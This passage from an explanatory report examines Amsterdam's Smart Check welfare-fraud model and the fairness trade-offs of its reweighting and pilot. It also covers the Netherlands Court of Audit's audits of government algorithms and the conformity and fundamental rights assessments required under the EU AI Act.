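| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong flags as a share of innocent people | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

The flags are equally accurate in both groups, yet an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The model makes one wrong flag for every right one. Group A has twice as many right flags, so it also has twice as many wrong ones, and they fall on fewer innocent people. In general:

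false positive rate = share of true cases caught × (true cases / innocent people) × (wrong flags / right flags)

Suppose the city sets a stricter threshold for group A, and the model now flags 120 of its members, 70 correctly and 50 wrongly. The model now wrongly flags 5% of each group, which would satisfy Amsterdam's definition. But 42% of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 50% in group B. The model also catches only 35% of the true cases in group A, but still catches half of those in group B.

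When groups have different proportions of true cases, an imperfect model cannot equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of true cases caught all at once. A more accurate model can still narrow all three gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

### The first bias and the reweighting

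In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although its inputs excluded nationality and sex, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

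The team tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out a widely used formula. It divides the number of cases one would expect in each category, if the label had nothing to do with the group, by the actual number. With 1,000 invented investigations, the weights would be:

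| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 350 | 1.17 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 350 | 0.88 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model gains less from using inputs that correlate with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its four categories in the same directions.

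The weights counteract a bias if caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If the labels were accurate, the weights add a bias, because the model learns a pattern that does not exist.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated the effect with accurate labels. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, partly by making the model miss more cases in the group that had more cases. When that group was a minority, the model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members, and these extra misses accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra misses.

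Their examples are mainly medical, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated. In welfare screening, a missed case spares someone an investigation. Reweighting shifts the burden of investigation to the group with fewer true cases, because it raises that group's scores.

In the city's tests, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the team wanted. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

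Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a whole, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. New York's combined categories of race and sex address part of this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added characteristic, and most contain too few people to test.

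### The live pilot

The reweighted model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the purpose was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also changed direction:

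| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, tests | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality with more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Sex with more wrong flags | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold, which the city could have raised, was too low. This is unsurprising because true cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants.

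Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have suited the old applications better than the new ones. Another possibility, though speculative, is that investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily. Staff decided which flags were wrong for both the pilot and the caseworkers, so this would explain why both appeared to flag these groups wrongly more often.

Chance may also have contributed. A percentage gap is weak evidence without the number of wrong flags. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 200 of the men and 244 of the women, the gap would still be 22%, but the probability would be about one in 70.

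Accounts differ on how directly the city compared the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The register supports Lighthouse Reports' account, because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If that account is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is based on their record with earlier applicants.

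Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would end. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". A project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the decision to the council's concerns. This account is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or with the totals that city staff calculated for the reporters.

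The public register marks Smart Check as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

### Did the checks work?

On a favourable reading, the city's safeguards worked. The city found a bias, tried to fix it, tested the revised model on a limited number of people and stopped when the fix failed. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. That loss is small compared with the harm from the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

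The project ended because of the pilot and a politician who was unwilling to defend it, not because of the assessments or outside reviews. The project team wanted to go on testing, for perhaps another 12 months. The pilot probably put some applicants through needless investigations, which the earlier re-investigations had been designed to avoid.

After Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, the process was still unfair because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

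The Participation Council had argued that the aim itself was wrong. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told reporters that the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination, and that it had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

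In June 2026, Amnesty International took up the broader objection, calling for a ban on risk profiling by governments and an immediate halt to its use (van Trigt, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says whether to stop altogether is a difficult question, but suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

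A better model might have passed the pilot, and the council's objection on proportionality would still have applied to it, so the pilot's failure does not prove the council right. The strength of the objection is that the city could have considered it in 2021, before paying for most of the technical work. Elected councillors could have debated whether to score every applicant, but they learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

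The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly and does not mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), a new advisory council may comment on projects without being asked, and the city executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. Members of the old council cannot join, and the executive can still go ahead with a project that the new council opposes.

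## Compliance audits by the Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audits Dutch ministries, which do not choose their auditor. Amsterdam, by contrast, chose most of the checks on Smart Check and decided what to do with the results. In 2022 the Court tested nine government algorithms against the same set of requirements, and six failed.

The Court is the country's supreme audit institution. It is independent of the cabinet and has "unique and special powers to audit", according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's slides *Eu-LISA Industry Roundtable on AI* (2024). Its regularity audits cover ministries' annual reports, and its performance audits examine whether policies have the intended effects. Ministers have good reason to cooperate. Parliament cannot formally clear a minister's accounts until it has received the Court's statement of approval for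 the national accounts, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026).

### Why the Court turned to algorithms

The Court started its first study of algorithms in early 2020, around the time of the SyRI ruling, when members of parliament were worried about discrimination. From 2013 to 2020, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to select claims for manual checks. DutchNews (2021) reported that Dutch citizenship was one of the model's factors for childcare benefit. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reported that the authorities penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud and pushed tens of thousands into poverty.

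For the first study, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), ministries submitted 86 algorithms that made predictions or recommended actions. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its own algorithms. The Court was able to examine every algorithm it identified, and concluded that algorithms need not be a black box to an independent auditor.

But a right to see records helps only if the records exist. When the Court tested its new audit framework on three algorithms, the officials responsible for two of them could not prove that they had the IT risks under control. One reason was that outside suppliers managed the algorithms, and the officials assumed without evidence that those suppliers had proper controls.

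### The audit framework

The Court compiled its requirements from existing laws and standards, including EU data protection law and an international standard for information security. The framework groups 63 questions under four perspectives. Ethics is a fifth perspective, but it has no separate questions because the Court linked ethical principles to questions under the other four.

| Perspective | Sample question | Evidence, for example | What counts as a failure |
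|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability (8 questions) | Has the agency recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? | Contract, service agreement, monitoring reports | The contract has no clear terms for the algorithm, so the agency cannot check it |
| Model and data (24) | Has the agency guarded against bias in the model? | Comparison of outcomes for different groups | Nobody has made the comparison |
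| Privacy (15) | Has the agency completed a data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one? | The completed assessment | No assessment exists |
| IT controls (16) | Does the agency update access rights when staff leave or change jobs? | List of accounts, compared with staff records | The agency cannot show who has access |
| Ethics (within the other four) | Can a person review the algorithm's decisions? | Work instructions, decision letters, objection procedure | The algorithm refuses applications without any possibility of human review |

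The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report on the nine algorithms, describes how auditors get from these questions to a verdict. The audited agency explains how it limits each risk and supplies documents to support its answer. At least two auditors then rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the agency can respond with more evidence. At least one finding changed as a result. A draft of the report said that the passport agency had no public privacy policy, and the agency then proved that it had one.

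Next, the auditors rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control starts at high, but they can lower the rating if the context or another safeguard reduces the risk. For example, they might lower it if an agency forgot to remove former employees' access to a model, but those employees can no longer enter the building or the network. An algorithm fails if a high risk remains on any of the key elements.

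### The nine algorithms

The Court looked for algorithms that had a large impact on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques, and excluded pilots and systems no longer in use.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver licensing agency | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
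| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for Covid business support | Failed | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps assess housing benefit claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | IT controls |
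| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed | Bias checks, privacy, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Outsourcing, IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Helps assess passport photos | Failed | Outsourcing, bias checks, privacy, IT controls |

The Court deliberately chose risky systems, so its finding that six of nine failed cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across government. All six failures involved weak IT controls, which an audit of the models alone would have missed. The Court had been reporting this problem in central government for years.

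In 2021 the Court found that algorithms made automatic decisions only in simple administrative tasks with no effect on private citizens. Yet four of the nine algorithms it audited in 2022 could approve some applications without an official's involvement, including claims for housing benefit and state pensions. The earlier finding relied on algorithms that ministries chose to submit, and the ministries may have left out important ones.

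### Traffic fines and crime forecasts

The Central Judicial Collection Agency's algorithm looks up the number plate recorded for a traffic offence in data from the vehicle registration authority, then adds a name and address to the fine. The auditors found a written agreement with that authority on service quality, and regular monitoring of availability, performance and disruptions. They concluded that the agency could send fines efficiently to the right people, but published no figure for how many fines were misdirected.

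The police's Criminality Anticipation System learns from past crime data to forecast where and when incidents are likely. If the police watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the data can exaggerate how dangerous those neighbourhoods are. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but the police record 60 in the one they patrol more heavily and 30 in the other. The model would treat the first as twice as dangerous, and if the police then sent more patrols there, they would record even more of its offences.

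The police had not checked for such bias or carried out a data protection impact assessment, and they had collected data on nationality that the model did not use. The Court showed that the police had no good way of knowing whether the forecasts were biased, but it did not show that they were.

In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister objected that the Court had applied general data protection law instead of the separate law on police data. The objection is serious for the privacy findings, because a compliance audit depends on applying the right rules, but it has little bearing on the findings about bias and IT controls.

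The government did not switch off the six algorithms that failed the audit. The state secretary for digitalisation asked ministries' information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using them, and was satisfied with their answers for the time being. This was a first-party check, so it was weaker evidence than the audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and urged the minister to make both organisations address the risks.

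### The 2024 survey and the algorithm register

Two years later, the Court surveyed 70 government organisations for its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The police reported the most, with 23. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

Only 167 of the 433 systems were early experiments, so these cannot account for all the missing assessments. More than half of the systems, or at least 217, had not been assessed. At least 50 of the unassessed systems were therefore not experimental.

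Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the Algorithm Register, the national public list that the government introduced after the childcare benefits scandal. Like the 5% of employers with published audits in New York, this is not a compliance rate, since DataGuidance's *Court of Audit publishes report on AI in central government* notes that organisations do not have to register every AI system. But DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 systems were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among them, about four-fifths of those in regular use were missing from the register.

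*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024) also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. The survey could not show how often organisations acted on this incentive, because they described and classified their own systems. US agencies have a similar incentive to avoid the high-impact label.

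### Follow-up in 2025 and 2026

When asked about the survey in the Tweede Kamer, the government agreed that sound risk analysis was important. It said that the AI Act would require it for high-risk systems, and that organisations could already use tools such as the IAMA, the human rights assessment Amsterdam had used for Smart Check. Organisations that had skipped the assessments could therefore still decide for themselves whether to assess non-high-risk systems.

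The government's algorithm guidance and register still had problems in October 2026. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on the local-government news site Gemeente.nu, reported that many organisations did not know about the guidance or found it too complex. It also described register entries as incomplete and purchased algorithms as a blind spot.

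The Court returned to individual algorithms in its audit of the 2025 accounts, published in May 2026. It examined a police algorithm called iTrechter and one that Customs uses for export checks. The Customs algorithm needed improvement, which is partly why the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) rated the government's export control policy "matig", or mediocre.

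In December the Court examined the large government databases of personal and business information that public services depend on, and found them insufficiently protected against disruption and misuse (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende*, 2026). The audit covered different systems from the 2022 one, so it does not show whether the six agencies had fixed their problems, but it does suggest that weak data security remained common in government.

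### Rebuilding a model to check it

Much of the Court's framework relies on documents and interviews. The white paper on machine learning that the Court wrote with four other European audit offices gives auditors more ways to examine the model itself. For example, they can reproduce the model by retraining it with the agency's data, code and settings, then compare its performance with what the agency reported.

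Suppose an agency reported that 70% of its fraud model's flags were correct. If auditors rebuild the model and get 69%, random steps in training could explain the difference. If they get 52%, they have good reason to ask whether the agency tested the model on cases used to train it, or kept poor records of how it built the model. Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own results, so auditors may often have trouble making this comparison.

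Successfully reproducing a model would not show that the original data was right. If investigators had wrongly labelled honest claimants as fraudsters, the rebuilt model would learn the same mistakes and appear just as accurate.

### What a pass or a failure can show

A failed control does not prove that anyone was harmed. The Social Insurance Bank could not show that only authorised staff had access to its pension algorithm, but it may still have assessed every application correctly. The passport photo case is more troubling because the National Office for Identity Data did not know which features of a photo its supplier's software used. Neither the agency nor the Court could rule out that the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often than others.

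Passing the audit does not establish that an algorithm is accurate. The main chart in the 2022 report covers 12 key elements, including whether the agency monitors the algorithm, but not the algorithm's error rate. The Benefits Intelligence Agency met the requirements, but the Court did not report how many of the agency's signals were wrong or what happened to the welfare recipients concerned.

Other inspectors have measured errors more directly. DutchNews (2026) reported that an inspection found a system the probation service uses to predict reoffending was wrong 20% of the time. The service uses it in about 44,000 cases a year, which would mean about 8,800 wrong results, and keeping complete access records would not reduce that number. Judges use the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release.

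An accurate and well-managed system can also serve a bad policy. In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Like Amsterdam's Participation Council, the commission objected to the practice itself, so better controls would not resolve its objection.

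When agencies disputed its findings, the Court replied that its requirements come from existing laws and standards, and that the risks can affect citizens. This is a good argument for acting before harm occurs. If a former employee can still change a benefits algorithm, the agency should remove that access without waiting for evidence of misuse.

The Court can go beyond compliance and assess the quality of policies through its performance audits, as it did when it rated export controls. The 2022 report also examined how one algorithm, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's model for Covid business support, worked in practice. The model approved low-risk applications automatically, and businesses received the money within five days. Officials checked the rest, and the model never rejected an application on its own. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied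 for and what they received, so the Court could not tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications.

The Court also warned that switching off algorithms has drawbacks. After the benefits office stopped using its risk model in 2020, it needed more staff to check claims, because the model had picked out those most likely to contain errors. The point about workload is fair, but it is a weak argument for that particular model, which had wrongly singled out families and used nationality in a way the Dutch data protection authority had found unlawful and discriminatory.

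## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines algorithms that ministries already use, whereas the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that it meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For most systems that help governments make decisions about people, the provider does this assessment itself. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, so no provider has yet had to complete an assessment.

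### A model taken from product safety

The Act's method comes from EU law on toys, machines and medical devices. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, EU product laws contain only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. For example, a law might require that a toy not endanger small children, and a standard would specify the tests. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

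A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for AI. Commission officials observe its meetings and review the results, but do not draft the text.

Conformity assessment suits products whose risks vary little from place to place. A laboratory can measure the force needed to pull a button off a teddy bear, and the result holds in every home. The effects of a benefits model, however, depend on who applies, how much time officers have and how long appeals take. A standard can specify how to test the model's accuracy, but a standard for judging whether an agency treats claimants fairly is much harder to write.

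### Which public uses are high-risk

The Act has two high-risk categories. One covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. The other is a list of uses in eight areas, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Many of them are public:

| Area | Public uses on the list, for example |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
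| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in water supply or road traffic |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading students |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
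| Justice and elections | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

A model that recommends whether somebody qualifies for a benefit is clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check is a harder case. It selected applications for investigation but did not itself assess eligibility, so a provider could argue that such a model falls outside the wording. It would still be safer to treat the model as high-risk, because the city used the investigations to decide who should receive welfare.

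According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. The provider makes that judgement. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to enter, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

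This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically evaluate personal matters such as finances or behaviour. In draft guidance on police systems, the European Commission applied this limit to a tool that estimates the danger to a victim of domestic violence. Most models that score individual benefit claims would probably count as profiling too.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the high-risk list. In the United States, by contrast, agencies can argue that an official's review stops a system from being the "principal basis" for a decision.

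The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, more than three months late. They will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

### One benefits model from classification to monitoring

Suppose a software company builds a machine-learning model that recommends whether applicants qualify for a disability allowance, and a regional benefits agency wants to buy it. The company is the provider and has to take these steps:

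| Step | What the Act requires | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Compare the intended purpose with the list | Benefit eligibility is on it |
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and repeat this throughout the system's life | Officers may accept a wrong recommendation without reading the file |
| Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | The training data includes few self-employed applicants |
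| Technical documentation | Describe the design, data, tests and limitations | The company records where its 30,000 training cases came from |
| Logs and human oversight | Record events automatically and let staff overrule the system | Officers see the main reasons for each recommendation |
| Testing | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security | The model is right in 95% of 10,000 past claims |
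| Quality management | Have written procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents | A named manager approves every new version |
| Conformity assessment | Check all of this against the Act | The company's own staff do it |
| Declaration and CE marking | Sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, as on toys and appliances | The mark appears on the software's start screen |
| Registration | Enter the system in the EU database | The agency also registers as a user |
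| Post-market monitoring | Collect data on performance and report serious incidents | The agency sends the company the results of appeals |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the assessment's three official steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the system's development process and monitoring match that documentation. The provider then signs the declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance.

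The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so whether a model passes depends largely on the targets the company chooses. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test claims came from self-employed people, and the model was right in 400 of those (80%) and in 9,100 of the other 9,500 (96%). Its overall accuracy would be 95%, which would meet a target of 90% for all claims together. But if the company had set the same target for each main type of applicant, it would have to improve the model or tell agencies not to use it for the self-employed.

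To test for bias by ethnicity or disability, the company needs data that EU privacy law protects especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers use such data if they cannot test for bias without it. Deployers such as the benefits agency may also use it to run their own tests, but the regulation does not require them to. Whoever runs the test must not give anyone else access to the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These are sensible privacy rules, but they will make it hard for outside researchers to repeat the test. The journalists who investigated Smart Check had to rely on totals from city staff for a similar reason.

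After launch, the company's monitoring depends on what the agency records. If the agency records only how many claims it processes, the company will not learn that officers are correcting one recommendation in five. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

### Internal control or a notified body

The procedure in which the provider checks its own system is called internal control. The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, which examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which systems need which:

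| System | Route | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses | Provider or notified body |
| Biometric system without full use of such standards | Notified body | Notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As in the two rows above | Provider or, on the notified-body route, the market surveillance authority |
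| System in any of the other seven areas, including benefits | Internal control | Provider |
| AI in a product with its own safety law | The procedure in that law | Depends on the product |

The Commission can also issue "common specifications" in place of missing standards. If it restricts part of a harmonised standard, a notified body has to assess only that part.

A market surveillance authority is the public body that enforces the Act after a system launches. For police and migration systems, governments must give this role to a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. Such an authority is more independent than a company that the provider selects and pays. But if a face recognition system it approved later proves unreliable, the same authority will have to investigate it.

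This arrangement covers only biometric systems. A tool that predicts reoffending or helps assess asylum claims needs no outside assessment, even though it could contribute to a prison sentence or a deportation.

Harmonised standards also affect the two groups differently. If the provider of a face recognition system does not apply them, it has to go to a notified body, whereas the provider of a benefits model loses the presumption of conformity but still assesses itself.

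The Commission can extend outside assessment, or parts of it, to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Union's list of specialisms in which notified bodies can qualify currently includes no code for benefits, hiring or policing systems, except biometric ones.

### When an authority builds its own system

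Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a public authority is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If Amsterdam launched Smart Check under these rules, and the model counted as high-risk, the city would have to manage its risks, write the technical documentation, sign the declaration of conformity and put a CE mark on the software, even if a contractor helped with the programming.

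An authority can also become a provider by accident. If a city buys a general tool for summarising documents and uses it to judge whether people qualify for rent support, it has changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one. It then takes on the provider's duties, perhaps without having seen any of the developer's tests.

Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the original provider will have to help in such cases by supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing. It will not have to do this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Cautious vendors will probably put that statement in every contract, so a city should read the terms before using a tool for a new purpose. A company that knowingly supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what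 information and access it will provide, which should help agencies with the problem that Barcelona Activa had with its search platform.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers can exempt some updates by describing them in advance. For example, the company can retrain the disability model each month on new claims without a new assessment if the model's documentation describes this retraining and the company stays within the stated limits. Extending the model to a different benefit is a substantial modification.

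If Amsterdam had reweighted Smart Check after a conformity assessment, the change would probably have counted as a substantial modification and required a new assessment, because it was meant to change which groups the model flagged. But the city would have carried out the new assessment itself, and its own tests had missed the bias that appeared in the live pilot.

Changes outside the software are easier to miss. In the invented housing benefit case, the city's new claim form changed what the data meant but didn't change the model. The provider might therefore see no reason for a new assessment, even though the scores could have become meaningless. Good monitoring should detect this, but only if the city tells the provider about the form.

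### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A provider cannot know how each agency will use its product, so the Act requires certain deployers to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, these deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

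Before first using a system, the deployer must describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

For the disability model, the agency might write that a wrong refusal could leave an applicant without money for a carer, that an officer will read every file before a refusal, and that a separate team will hear complaints within two weeks. None of this appears in the company's technical documentation, because another agency might use the same model to refuse claims much faster.

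| | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Provider, sometimes with a notified body | Deployer |
| Question | Does the system meet the Act's requirements? | Whom could this use of the system harm, and how? |
| When | Before sale or first use, and after a substantial modification | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| Result | Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Completed template for the market surveillance authority |

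A public body that builds its own system must do both. Deployers may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the provider. The 2026 amendments also let them refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that privacy law often requires. This saves work, but a privacy assessment may contain little about a person who loses an allowance because accurate data was used correctly.

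The main weakness is that the deployer only has to describe the harms. Article 27 sets no standard for passing the assessment. Its six elements do not include consulting the people affected or judging whether the benefits justify the risks, the question Amsterdam's Participation Council raised about Smart Check. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval. Public bodies must also enter a summary in the EU database, though the public cannot see the entries for police and migration systems.

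*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so national authorities may examine a system's effect on rights more rigorously before they use it. The provider's duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU so that AI products can circulate freely. On this reading, a city could refuse to launch any benefits model until claimants' representatives had commented, but a country could not add a new test to the requirements for the CE mark.

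### The delay and the missing standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the standards were late and governments had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs.

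CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. Providers that follow a published standard gain the presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

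The quality management standard would help the company with the disability model organise its work, but it does not specify how accurate the model should be or how to test it for bias. Face recognition providers could not use the standard to avoid notified bodies, because that choice depends on standards for the system itself.

The Commission had proposed that the rules apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Agencies can now plan their purchases, but if the standards are late again, providers will have to interpret phrases such as "sufficiently representative" on their own.

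### Systems already in use

High-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption does not expire for private users, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

A benefits agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for 32 months without a conformity assessment or a fundamental rights impact assessment. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, not just the copy in use. If one agency starts using the disability model before the deadline, the company can keep selling the same version to other agencies afterwards.

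This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. Suppose the company finds in 2028 that its model often wrongly refuses self-employed people. A thorough redesign could make the model subject to all the high-risk rules at once, while a minor adjustment might not. Agencies can protect themselves by writing the Act's requirements into contracts they sign before December 2027.

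### Who writes the standards

The standards will determine much of what the Act means in practice, so it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants and the minutes of meetings. The group had already asked for some of this information, and the Commission had replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

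The European Commission defended the standard-setting process to the Ombudsman. It said that seven of its officials were registered as observers, that about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, and that it would assess each finished standard against the Act before citing it. But it described the drafting as a private, "market driven" activity and said it had no power over the technical content as long as a standard met the legal requirements.

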